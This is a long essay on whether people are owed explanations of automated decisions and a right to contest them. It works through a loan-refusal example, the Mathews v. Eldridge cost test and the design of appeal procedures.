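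Vredenburgh's answer rests on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to represent their interests to whoever makes the rules, plan their lives to satisfy the rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without learning the charge, can do none of these.

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on the discretion of powerful people and institutions. Justifying such a limit requires showing that it protects a threatened, weighty interest better than any alternative would, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. People have a weighty interest in self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they can't realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute goods such as credit.

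The three abilities call for different explanations. To plan, an applicant needs to know the rule and what generally causes people to repay or default. To influence the rule or hold the bank to account, she needs what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. Facts about the output are often not enough. Kyle Behm was rejected for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people wouldn't know how to respond to a "red" score unless someone told them why the employer thought the test was relevant.

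One difficulty is that an explanation tailored to each applicant would be expensive, while a cheap, simple one might be useless. Vredenburgh proposes that organisations describe their rules in general terms and that people get free expert help in using them, as welfare claimants once did from caseworkers. Robodebt offers some support for this. When campaigners publicised the averaging method, people could correct their debts without learning how the department had processed their own files. The experts would also see many cases, so they might notice if one employer kept rejecting people like Behm.

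Vredenburgh asks less of the bank's reasons than Binns does. The bank has to state its rule and explain why it thinks the rule is appropriate, but it doesn't have to show that every reasonable person could accept the rule. A bank that wrote "we count postcodes because defaults cluster by area" would at least tell the applicant what she was arguing against, and could satisfy Vredenburgh while still failing Binns's test.

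Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people certain duties of consideration, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates those duties. If so, the bank may have wronged the applicant in how it considered her case, and explaining the decision afterwards wouldn't necessarily put that right.

### What the public needs to know

Most of the debate has concerned explanations to decision-subjects, as Strandburg observed in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019). Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that decision-makers who govern owe explanations primarily to the political community as a whole. His publicity requirement is that reasonably competent members of the community be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority.

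The argument depends on a comparison with consent. Consent is doubtful if a person doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and she can't withdraw it if she doesn't know it is still in force. Lazar thinks the same is true when a community authorises someone to exercise power. He imagines a town whose computer secretly picks 100 residents to be litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. He may be one of the 100, but he can't prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority over you.

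The public can therefore have a complaint even when the applicant doesn't. Suppose a government lender uses a secret rule to refuse a loan to someone who would certainly have defaulted. The applicant may have lost nothing she was entitled to, but other citizens still have a grievance, because an institution acting in their name used its power in a way they couldn't check.

To meet the publicity requirement, the lender only has to be able to explain a decision when called on, and explaining the system as a whole will often be enough. Citizens need to know which rules the lender applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, who made the important choices and who authorised them to do so, but they don't need a technical account of a neural network.

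Lazar would also have decision-makers show that their results are robust. Suppose the bank tested two equally accurate models, which scored the applicant 0.73 and 0.81, and arbitrarily chose the first. Her card debt may well have lowered both scores, but a notice that mentions only the debt omits that she would have received the loan if the bank had chosen the other model.

A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, as when a patient prefers a drug that works to one whose workings doctors understand. Lazar replies that researchers can test the drug in trials, and that patients have good reason to trust doctors who want them to recover. By contrast, a court that detains a defendant never finds out whether he would have offended, and a lender's interests often conflict with the borrower's. Another objection is that people would game a system they understood. Lazar proposes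 explaining sensitive details to elected representatives in a secure setting, which is possible because the duty to explain is owed to the community as well as the individual.

Lazar doubts that public reason is the most important requirement. He allows that officials' reasons should perhaps be ones that nobody could reasonably reject, but thinks it probably matters more that they are on the public record, so that people can object. He also thinks a justification can't replace an explanation. A bank's lawyers could construct a good defence of a refusal afterwards without finding out how the bank reached it, and the public most needs to know how a decision came about when it was unjustified.

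In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject most versions of these arguments. They consider a right to have a specific decision explained, a right grounded in public reason and a right to an account of the whole system. In most cases they find the right superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to secure what its defenders want. They accept that some unjust decisions would be exposed only by an explanation, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar uses of science in policy.

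This criticism is strongest against explanations of single outputs. Random checks by independent reviewers will probably find more errors than applicants reading their own notices. But reviewers can only check decisions against a rule. They can't learn from a sample whether 0.80 is a fair cutoff, so the bank still has to defend the cutoff to somebody.

### Shared standards can be unjust

Benton (2022), in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, criticises Binns's appeal to public reason, arguing that shared values are not necessarily neutral. Liberal principles favour some ways of life over others, and a society can agree on a norm whose harm becomes visible only in hindsight. In a country where nearly everybody thinks husbands should manage a household's money, a bank that marked down married women who applied for loans alone could defend its rule by standards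 that most of its customers accepted.

Binns could reply that public reason appeals to what reasonable people could accept as equals, not what most people happen to believe. That reply works against the imaginary bank, but it relies on a particular understanding of equality, which changes over time. Benton therefore proposes auditing a society's implicit moral assumptions every generation. The auditors would need moral standards of their own, so the audit doesn't escape the problem, but it does give the bank's regulator a reason to treat the table of acceptable reasons as provisional and to look hardest at the ones nobody disputes. Benton also points out that public reason presupposes a liberal society, so a vendor that sells the same scoring model worldwide can't rely on it for a single global standard.

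### Too thin to choose a cutoff

Lechterman accepts that public reason can screen out parochial or badly reasoned justifications, but considers it "of little help" with most current disputes because both sides already argue in terms that everyone could accept.

The bank's cutoff may do little to justify a decision, because it can be set without counting the loan's effects on the borrower. Suppose, for illustration, that a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $4,000. If p is the probability of repayment, the bank gains on average from lending when p × 1,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 4,000. The lowest worthwhile score is therefore the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is 4,000 / 5,000, or 0.80. Suppose also that the borrower benefits by $500 if she repays and suffers $1,000 of damage if she defaults.

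| What the calculation includes | Gain if repaid | Loss on default | Cutoff | Applicant at 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank only | $1,000 | $4,000 | 0.80 | Refused |
| The bank, and the borrower's benefit | $1,500 | $4,000 | 0.727 | Accepted |
| The bank, and the borrower's benefit and damage | $1,500 | $5,000 | 0.769 | Refused |

A reasonable person could defend any of these cutoffs. The bank can argue that it must protect depositors, the applicant that a loan would improve her life, and a debt counsellor that lenders shouldn't tempt people into default. Public reason rules out a higher cutoff for women, but it doesn't determine whose gains and losses to count or how to value them. Binns calls it only "a partial answer", and this example suggests that it leaves a lot unanswered. Still, if the bank had to publish its calculation, people could see that it had left out the borrower's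 gains and losses, and they could argue about that.

### Does a private bank owe public reasons?

Philosophers developed public reason mainly for laws, which the state enforces by coercion. Some extend it to anyone with power to make decisions for others. Binns accepts, however, that governments may have to meet stricter standards than companies and that some choices are properly private. For example, few people object when dating sites match users by gender and sexuality.

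Ownership seems the wrong basis for deciding what reasons an institution owes people. Vredenburgh's test is whether people are unable to avoid the institution, and Lazar's is whether it governs them. A private company can meet either test. As more lenders adopted the same score, the bank's claim to be deciding only about its own money weakened, and so did any claim that it owed the applicant only a lawful decision and a true reason. Vredenburgh adds that where banks use a variety of scoring models, applicants need less detail about any one model, because a refusal by one bank matters less.

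Lazar, writing about digital platforms, argues that consent carries little moral weight unless the person had a reasonable alternative. An applicant who needs credit and can get it only from lenders with the same terms has no such alternative, so on this view her consent to the bank's terms when she applied carries little moral weight.

Binns argues that public reason should apply to banks as well as legislatures, because legislators can't anticipate how every system will develop. Even if a bank says it already obeys the law, a breach of discrimination law may be discovered only when the bank has to explain itself. Having to give reasons also forces the bank to decide in advance what its model is for and what limits it must respect.

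### Giving accounts before standards are settled

Accountability involves checking conduct against a standard but can't supply that standard, so Lechterman thinks the parties must first agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by what standard. They often don't agree on this when AI is involved. For example, a company might design a credit-rating algorithm to widen access to loans, reduce defaults and limit the influence of loan officers' whims. The algorithm might achieve all of this and still treat some people unfairly. People who judge it by the company's intentions, by its results or by how it treats each person will reach different verdicts, and they can't learn which of these matters most from a fuller account of how it works.

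Publishing more standards doesn't necessarily improve accountability. Lechterman cites a 2019 study that counted 84 initiatives to define ethical principles for AI, and warns that organisations can choose the ones that burden them least. A bank could then fully justify its conduct under a code it chose because it was easy to meet.

Even so, Lechterman thinks that demanding an account can prompt people to settle what the standard should be, and that a forum can condemn violations of basic human rights before they agree on the rest. Documentation and impact assessments (forecasts of the harm a system might do) preserve facts that people will need once they agree. A regulator that hasn't yet decided whether using postcodes is fair can still require the bank to record how it uses them and which rejected applicants it would have accepted without them, so that those applicants can be identified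 if the regulator later decides the practice is unfair.

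## Should people have an individual right to contest, and what form should it take?

When a bank has to give reasons for refusing an applicant, she can dispute them, but she also needs someone who must hear her argument and can change the result. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process often gives people such a hearing when the government decides against them. It doesn't bind private companies, so the bank can refuse her without a hearing. *The Scored Society*, which the law professor Danielle Citron wrote with Frank Pasquale, argues that the due process tradition should also shape the safeguards around credit scores, including a real chance to challenge decisions based on them. Whether the tradition should extend to credit scoring depends on the purpose of hearings.

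### What a hearing is for

The most obvious reason for a right to contest is that a hearing can correct errors. An applicant may know that the missed payment on her file was her former husband's, which the bank could not have learned by testing its model. But few people appeal, so this reason alone supports only a fairly modest right.

A hearing also shows respect for the person by letting her give her own account of her life to whoever is judging her. She has a claim to that even if she turns out to be wrong. Lyons and colleagues found that many respondents to the Australian government's proposed AI principles accepted the ability to contest as valuable in itself, while others saw it as a means to fairness or accountability. The difference matters because if contestation is only a means to, say, transparency, a company could claim to satisfy the principle by handing out explanations, without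 ever hearing a challenge.

The possibility of a hearing also constrains officials, even in cases that never reach one. Like the writers in Pettit's newspaper, staff who may have to defend a decision have a reason to make it more carefully.

Finally, people may find an outcome easier to accept after a fair hearing. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, cite the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people's behaviour towards public authorities depends heavily on whether they think the procedure was fair. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Tyler holds that people look for a chance to speak, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment and reasons they can understand. But a polite hearing that never changes anything might placate people just as well. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* therefore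 insists that the second look be more than "theatrical" and proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed, which would let outsiders check whether the hearings ever make a difference.

### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

Hearings cost money, and American courts have a test for when the government must pay for one. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare office must hold a hearing before it stops someone's payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on being poor, that medical reports settle most cases, and that anyone who won later would get back pay. The dissenting justices pointed out that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home to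 foreclosure.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, summarise what the *Mathews* test weighs: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden. Suppose L is what a person loses if the decision is wrong, p is the risk of error under the existing procedure, q is the risk with the extra safeguard, and C is what the safeguard costs the government per case. The test then requires the safeguard, roughly, when

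L × (p − q) > C

Judges weigh these factors loosely, without calculating, but an invented example shows how the test works. A welfare office uses software to decide whose payments to stop. Someone it cuts off by mistake loses $6,000 before a later hearing corrects the mistake. The software is wrong in 10% of cases, and a hearing beforehand would reduce that to 4%. Each hearing costs $250, plus an average of $200 in payments to ineligible people while they wait. The expected benefit of a hearing beforehand is $6,000 × 0.06, or $360, and the cost is $450, so the office need not hold one.

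If losing $6,000 also gets the family evicted, and that makes the true loss $10,000, the benefit of the hearing rises to $600 and the office has to hold it. This is more or less the difference between *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, since the Court thought that people on welfare had nothing else to live on. The error rates are just as hard to settle. In *Mathews*, the two sides offered reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed to a late stage.

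The test also leaves out much of what hearings are for. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in the year of the ruling that it gives no separate weight to respect for the person. It also treats the existing error rate as fixed, although officials who expect to face hearings may make fewer errors. Finally, it counts only mistakes in applying a rule. If a government lender refused our applicant because her 0.73 was below the 0.80 cutoff, p would be zero, and a hearing about the cutoff would have no value to her under the test.

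### Citron's argument about software

Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argued early on that the procedural protections in American law no longer suited automated systems. The law had long required officials to give a person notice and a hearing when deciding that person's case on its facts. An agency making a general rule did not have to hold hearings, but it normally had to let the public comment first. Citron cites two Supreme Court cases about taxes in Denver, which held that landowners had a right to be heard about a special tax that depended on their particular circumstances, but not about an across-the-board one.

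Software can both make policy and apply it to individuals, while escaping the safeguards meant for each. When programmers translate a benefits policy into code, they often change it unintentionally, as happened in Colorado. The public never gets to comment on the altered version, which the software then applies to each claimant. Some agencies also choose policies because they are easier to automate. In Massachusetts, according to a legal services worker whom Citron quotes, technology specialists talked officials out of benefits rules that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

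A hearing may be of little use to a claimant, because hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right and an expert witness who could explain the software's logic would be very expensive. Citron expects courts using the *Mathews* test to refuse to pay for one, because the test is bad at comparing a large fixed cost with a benefit that accumulates over many cases.

In the invented welfare office, suppose an expert would charge $60,000 to work out what the code does, and that this would reduce the risk of error from 10% to 2%. For one claimant the benefit is $6,000 × 0.08, or $480, so the request looks unreasonable. But if the software assesses 10,000 people a year and the office corrects it for everyone, the benefit is $4.8 million. The expert is worth the fee if the correction reaches more than 125 people. *Mathews* doesn't forbid a judge from doing the larger calculation, since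 the Court said it was judging procedures by how they work in most cases, but a judge deciding only one claimant's request may not think to do it.

Citron proposes that officials investigate and test the systems themselves instead of relying on claimants to find the faults. What she calls an inquisitorial model of quality control would partly replace the contest between claimant and agency. She thought the last century's procedures could not repair the damage. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compares reports from several countries and comes to the milder conclusion that automation has profoundly transformed the core guarantees but has not neutralised them.

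### An individual right as well as regulation

Most American proposals for regulating AI have concentrated on finding faults across whole systems, through audits and impact assessments, and have treated an individual right to contest decisions as unnecessary. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right in addition to such regulation. They model it on due process, adapt it to decisions made quickly and in large numbers, and would apply it to private companies as well.

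An individual right to contest and regulatory oversight can't easily replace each other. A regulator may reasonably approve an imperfect lending model if every available alternative is worse, but an applicant whom the bank has confused with another customer still has a complaint about her own case. A right to contest doesn't help people who don't know that anything went wrong. Solove argues in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* that privacy lawmakers often expect individual rights to do far more than they can.

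An individual right might even do harm if it made regulation look unnecessary. Lyons and colleagues cite a warning from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, that governments have used the existence of appeals "to resist oversight and reform". They conclude that contestation should be the last line of defence, after lawful design and consultation with the people a system will affect. This seems right, and it suggests that a legislature should never accept an appeals process as a reason to drop an audit.

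### Four ways to write the right

Kaminski and Urban sort contestation procedures by two features. The first is whether lawmakers spell out the procedure in advance, such as deadlines and the form of a complaint (a contestation rule), or only declare that a right exists and leave others to work out the procedure (a contestation standard). The second is whether the law also defines what would make the decision wrong (a substantive right) or only provides a process (a procedural right). Kaminski and Urban illustrate the four resulting archetypes with existing law.

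| | Law provides only a process | Law also gives grounds for winning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps set in advance | Copyright takedowns under America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Disputed card charges under America's Fair Credit Billing Act |
| Steps left open | The right to contest automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |

Under the copyright procedure, a film company tells a video site that an upload infringes its copyright, and the site removes the video to protect itself from liability. The uploader can send a counter-notice saying the removal was a mistake. The site must then restore the video after 10 to 14 business days unless the company sues. Every step has a form and a deadline, but the site never has to decide whether the video infringes the copyright.

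The card procedure is just as detailed and also defines what counts as an error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. The customer has 60 days from the statement to write to the card company. The company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it can't try to collect the disputed amount until then.

The right to be forgotten lets a person ask a search engine to remove results about them that are, for instance, outdated or irrelevant. The law sets those grounds, and the search engine has to weigh them against the public's interest in finding the page. European law largely left search engines to design a way of doing so.

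The GDPR's right to contest is the least specific of the four. It lets people contest certain automated decisions but doesn't specify how, or on what grounds they should win. In practice the company decides these details, and Lyons and colleagues quote Kaminski's doubt that a company whose interests differ from its users' will provide an adequate process.

Something like the card procedure would serve the refused applicant best. If the law listed mistaken identity and the use of forbidden information as errors, and gave the bank 30 days to answer, she would know what she had to show and when to expect a reply. Listing errors works for card charges because a missing parcel is easy to define, but legislators could hardly list in advance every way a cutoff might be unfair. The sensible form for lending is therefore probably a mixture of fixed steps for everyone, specific grounds for the errors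 that lawmakers can describe, and a general ground for unjustified rules that an outside body interprets as cases arise.

### From notice to remedy

In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) turned the main features of Australian administrative law, which governs challenges to government decisions, into questions for people designing appeals against automated decisions. They also drew four policy choices from the Australian submissions: what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable, and what type of review they get. Together with Landau and colleagues' recommendations, this work suggests a sequence of nine choices. The table shows one defensible way to make them for a benefit cut and a loan refusal.

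| Choice | Stopping a welfare benefit | Refusing a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before payments stop | With the refusal |
| Who may challenge | The recipient, a representative or a group | The same |
| What they may challenge | Data, output, rule and use of the system | Data, output and rule |
| Time limits | 60 days to challenge, 30 to answer | The same |
| Burden of proof | On the agency | On the bank, once the applicant says what she disputes |
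| Who decides | Another official, then a tribunal | Another employee, then an ombudsman |
| Standard of review | Whether the decision was right | Whether the bank followed a rule it can justify |
| Remedy | Restored payments and back pay | A fresh decision and a corrected file |
| Meanwhile | Payments continue | No loan, but no mark on her credit record |

**Notice.** Landau and colleagues want the government to notify the public before it adopts a system, so that people can object before it harms anyone. They also want it to tell each person when software has played a part in their case, even if an official signs the decision. If a loan officer may approve only people who score above 580, they point out, the score has already ruled out an applicant with 580. The notice also has to reach people, and they have to understand it. Citron describes people whom a computer system wrongly identified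 as owing child support and who lost by default because they never received notice.

Australian law generally lets people challenge a decision only if it affected them. Several respondents to the Australian consultation wanted to let lawyers, government bodies and other groups act on an affected person's behalf, and to allow class actions, because software often harms people as members of a group. Victoria's information commissioner wanted to go further and allow challenges by people whom an algorithm might affect in future. Someone could then challenge a lending rule before applying for a loan, but almost anybody could bring a challenge, so this approach suits challenges to rules much better than challenges to single decisions.

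A reviewer who considers only the information the model used will tend to reach the same answer. Landau and colleagues therefore recommend that software never replace the legal criteria. If the law grants treatment when it is a "medical necessity" and the model considers six factors, a patient must be able to present a seventh. The same principle would let a loan applicant present a signed contract for a new job, even if the model had no field for it.

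**Time limits.** Respondents worried that slow procedures would cause further hardship, so a deadline for the organisation matters at least as much as one for the challenger. Deadlines also affect how long an organisation must keep its records. Landau and colleagues say a system must be able to reproduce a decision when somebody challenges it, which requires records of each version of the model. A bank that updates its model every month but gives applicants 60 days to complain has to keep the old versions for at least 60 days plus the time it takes to hear the case.

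**Burden of proof.** *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the organisation should have to show that its decision was fair and followed the relevant rules. The organisation has the records and chose the system, and Robodebt showed what can happen when the burden falls on the person affected. A bank can still reasonably ask a loan applicant to say what she thinks is wrong, but if she says that a missed payment wasn't hers, the bank should have to show that it was.

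The Law Council of Australia suggested that challenges to government decisions go to internal review, then an independent regulator, then a court, and that private companies try to resolve disputes internally before a regulator steps in. Internal review is quick, and the organisation can usually reverse its own decision. Adobe warned that small businesses would struggle to provide it, but they could pay into a shared ombudsman scheme instead. Most respondents who raised the matter wanted a human reviewer, though such reviewers may not be reliable. Lyons and colleagues also mention a proposal by the legal scholar Marco Almada for a trusted outside program to check decisions automatically. Such a program could confirm that an organisation had applied its own rules without making it reveal its model, but could not determine whether the rules were fair.

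**The standard of review.** In Australia, a merits reviewer considers whether a decision was the right one given the facts, law and policy, while a court conducting judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful. Merits review won't help an applicant who scored 0.73 if the reviewer has to accept the bank's policy, even though it sounds more generous than judicial review. An ombudsman would go too far by choosing the bank's cutoff, so under the approach in the table, the bank has to justify its cutoff but still chooses the number.

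An Australian merits reviewer can make a new decision, while a court in judicial review can only send the case back. Sending back an automated decision may achieve nothing, because the same model will give the same score to the same file. If a bank customer complains that a model used her postcode, the bank can't always just delete that input. It may have to train another model or have an employee decide without one. A good remedy should also require the organisation to look for other people with the same problem.

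*Goldberg* and *Mathews* differ on whether a decision should take effect while it is being contested, and so do two of Kaminski and Urban's examples. The card customer keeps the disputed money until the company has answered, but the uploader's video stays offline until the site has processed the counter-notice. The side that isn't kept waiting has less reason to resolve the dispute quickly. If an agency keeps paying a benefit recipient who then loses her challenge, it loses some money, but if it stops paying, she may lose her home, as Eldridge did. A lender can't sensibly pay out a loan while it considers whether to lend, so the most it can do is prevent the refusal from hurting the applicant elsewhere.

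### Preparing for challenges before the system runs

A procedure that starts with a notice comes too late to influence how somebody built the system. Alfrink and co-authors, who define contestability broadly, reviewed the research literature and put together a framework that covers the whole life of a system. It has five features, which a lender might apply as follows:

- *Built-in safeguards:* a second program checks each refusal and flags disagreements.
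- *Interactive control:* a loan officer can correct an input or override the result.
- *Explanations:* applicants learn how the bank reached its decision and why it considers the decision justified.
- *Requests for human review:* an applicant can ask a person with the power to change the decision to look at it again.
- *Tools for scrutiny:* outsiders get documentation about how the system works and performs.

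The framework adds six practices for the people who develop and run the system. They assess likely harm before they start and set limits on the system. They take an "agonistic" approach to development, which means inviting the people the system will affect to argue with the developers about what to measure and predict. They test the system before launch and monitor it afterwards. They also reduce risks in the setting where it is used, for example by training staff, and submit to third-party oversight.

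Landau and colleagues reached many of the same conclusions from a two-day workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates in January 2024. Their 17 recommendations concern American government systems and are more concrete about how agencies buy and test software. Contracts should require suppliers to make contestability a core feature. Agencies should test the appeals process on real cases before launch, with people who differ in language, income and education, and should train the judges who will hear the appeals. Agencies must always consider not automating, and they need a way to stop using a system (an "off-ramp") if it proves too hard to contest. The recommendations were meant to build on an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

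Agencies will find the recommendation to have an off-ramp, a way to stop using the system, the hardest to follow, because by the time they need it they will have spent the money and may have dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Landau and colleagues suggest treating a high rate of challenges as a warning sign, which is sensible as long as nobody treats a low rate as proof that the system is working well.

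Neither the framework nor the recommendations are based on tests of which procedures help people most. Yurrita and colleagues noticed that researchers had seldom asked people subject to automated decisions what they need, so they interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. They presented a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam had designed to estimate the probability that an owner was illegally renting to tourists, and asked participants how they would contest being flagged. Beyond an appeal form, participants wanted to talk to officials and outside advisers to make sense of the information, get support from the city and from others in the same position, and find out who was responsible for what.

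The interviews support adding advice and group action to the nine choices, but the evidence is limited. The city had never used the system, so participants were imagining an accusation. People with a home to rent out may also be better able to argue with a city government than people who have just lost a welfare benefit.

### Cost, strategic challenges and unequal access

Many lenders could probably afford a right with all these parts if it began with a quick check and kept fuller review for a second stage. A full hearing for everybody would cost far more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and refuses 20,000, and 2,000 of the people refused ask for a review. If an employee can check a file for $50, the reviews cost $100,000. If 100 cases go on to an ombudsman at $1,000 each, that adds another $100,000, and the total comes to $2 per application.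 Governments could pay for hearings with some of the money they save by automating. According to Citron, Florida cut the workforce of its benefits department by 43% after automating the work.

People may also use a right to contest for purposes that have little to do with errors, as some evidence from copyright takedowns suggests. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2019) cites a study of 320 takedown notices in which about 20% of senders made weak copyright claims, and it reports similar results of its own. In larger studies of roughly 300,000 and 500,000 complaints, a small fraction of senders, mainly copyright protection companies and trade associations, filed most of the complaints.

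Those senders are mostly businesses trying to remove other people's material, so their behavior is weak evidence of how often benefit recipients would abuse an appeal. The takedown system is more useful for showing how incentives encourage weak claims. A notice usually gets its sender what they want before anybody examines the claim, whereas an applicant who contests a loan refusal gets nothing until a reviewer agrees with her. Continuing a benefit during an appeal does give some people a reason to appeal without a good case, and the best remedy is to decide those appeals quickly. Automation could create a new version of the problem, and Landau and colleagues recommend research into "out-of-control" contestability, such as AI bots that flood an agency with comments.

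Unequal access is the most serious of these objections, because it can make the right widen the gaps it should narrow. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, told the government that contestability only gives people opportunities, and that some have less knowledge, money or time to use them. Lyons, Velloso and Miller describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some who hadn't appealed didn't know how, and some expected no reply. Landau and colleagues add that legal aid organisations have very limited capacity and that appealing can mean taking time off work or away from caring for someone.

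Plain forms, translation and free advice would help more people contest decisions, as would letting an advocate file on someone's behalf. Organisations can also review decisions without waiting for a request. A welfare office could have an official check every proposed benefit cut above a certain amount and, when a challenge succeeds, correct every file with the same fault. Challenges by confident, well-advised claimants would then also benefit people who never complained.

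### Will the organisation listen?

All of this assumes that the organisation will act on a challenge. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that researchers have focused too much on system features and procedural steps, when contestation depends more on what people in an organisation know, expect and do. Staff need to understand the software well enough to question it, and managers have to treat criticism as part of the job. The article compares contestation to quality control and whistleblowing, which also rely on habits that take an organisation years to build.

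Its authors worked on several AI projects, including a German one that developed tools for police intelligence and whose consortium was one-third ethicists and legal scholars. They observe that designers see contestability as a way to make a system better and therefore more successful. If nobody could effectively challenge the system, its designer would regard abandoning it as a failure, while the people it affects might regard that as the best outcome. Outsiders also have difficulty contesting the decision to buy a system, because sellers withhold information and it is often unclear whether third parties may challenge the purchase.

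According to the article, practices of contesting AI are still emerging, and researchers can mostly just imagine or propose them. Its strongest example of institutional advice is a questionnaire for police forces, from Interpol and a United Nations research institute, about how likely people are to suffer because they can't challenge an AI system's output. A force might learn from the questionnaire that its procedures are weak and still not improve them.

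Robodebt is better evidence for the argument, because a better appeal form would have made no difference to departments that had no system for learning from the tribunal's rulings. Still, a willing organisation can't do much without suitable software. Citron found that the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Without those records, an official who wanted to help a claimant could not have found out what the computer had done.

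## What evidence does a person need to challenge an automated decision?

If officials in Colorado and Texas couldn't find out what their own computers had done, the claimants had even less information. A person contesting a decision must show a reviewer that something is wrong with it, and the evidence she needs depends on what she thinks went wrong. The most developed kinds of explanation in computer science are designed for recourse, so they often omit that evidence.

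### Changing the file or disputing it

Let x be the information in the bank's file about the loan applicant, and let f be its decision rule, which takes a file and returns a loan or a refusal. Recourse searches for a different file, x′, that she could bring about and that would get her the loan:

minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = loan and x′ being feasible for her

The cost is the money, time or effort it would take her to get from x to x′. This problem assumes that x is true and that f is a good rule. She can contest the decision by claiming that the bank recorded x wrongly, that f is a bad rule, or that the bank shouldn't use f at all.

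Suppose the model takes 0.02 off her score for every $1,000 of card debt and 0.09 for a missed payment. Her file shows $6,000 of card debt and one missed payment, which was really her former husband's. She scores 0.73 and needs 0.80.

| What she does | Result | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks recourse | Paying off $3,500 raises her score to 0.80 | $3,500 |
| Contests the file | Removing the missed payment raises her score to 0.82 | Proof that the payment wasn't hers |
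| Contests the rule | Depends on the new rule | Records of how other borrowers with a missed payment behaved |
| Contests the use of scores | The bank decides some other way | An argument that scores shouldn't decide loans |

A program that searches for recourse would never find the mistake, because it considers only things she can change, and she can't change when a past payment was made. The bank's advice about card debt would be accurate, but she would be paying $3,500 to get around somebody else's error. Huang and Grote think this problem is general. The facts that help people contest a decision, such as race or age, tend to be ones they can't change, so a single explanation can't be expected to help with both recourse and contesting the decision.

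Recourse can also fail to reverse the decision, because one change often causes another. If the applicant pays off the card from her savings and the model also counts savings, she may still fall short of 0.80.

### When is a refusal wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues give contestation a formal treatment to match the one recourse already has. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with her true details repays, and τ the threshold the bank has chosen. The bank knows none of these except τ. It has a model, p̂, and a file, x̃, either of which may be inaccurate. That gives three decisions to compare:

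- The *normatively correct* decision is to lend if y = 1.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to lend if p(x) > τ.
- The *actual* decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ.

She can contest a refusal on normative grounds if it differs from the first decision, and on epistemic grounds if it differs from the second. The refusal is epistemically wrong if her true probability of repaying is 0.82 and correct if it is 0.73, whether or not she would actually have repaid.

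Both standards are the bank's own. Freiesleben and colleagues chose them because most disputes end in negotiation, where a bank can't easily dismiss its own principles. But this choice means their definitions don't help an applicant who thinks τ is too high.

Freiesleben and colleagues then examine three popular kinds of explanation. A counterfactual describes a very similar file that would have got the opposite result. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around the applicant's file and shows which way each detail pushes the score. Anchors finds a few details that are enough to produce the same result for nearly all similar files. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a bigger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a clash with common sense, even when common sense is right, establishes only that the model errs on some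 file close to hers. The mistake may affect somebody slightly different, and it doesn't prove that the model is broken, because most models make mistakes somewhere.

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about explanations, partly because they require them to provide only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn a decision. For example, if the explanation for a refused loan looks strange, a bank could sensibly reopen the application without promising to grant the loan.

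They worry more about who chooses the explanation. Suppose a job applicant would have got an interview with another year's experience, and would also have got one if he were white. The employer has an incentive to tell him only about the experience. Even an honest employer would have trouble checking for discrimination, because a model's decision may stay the same when race or sex changes alone but differ when both change. With k such yes-or-no features there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

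Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is proof of an error in the person's file. If a credit applicant proves that a missed payment on her file wasn't hers, and the bank's model approves the corrected file, the bank can't uphold the rejection without doubting the model it relies on.

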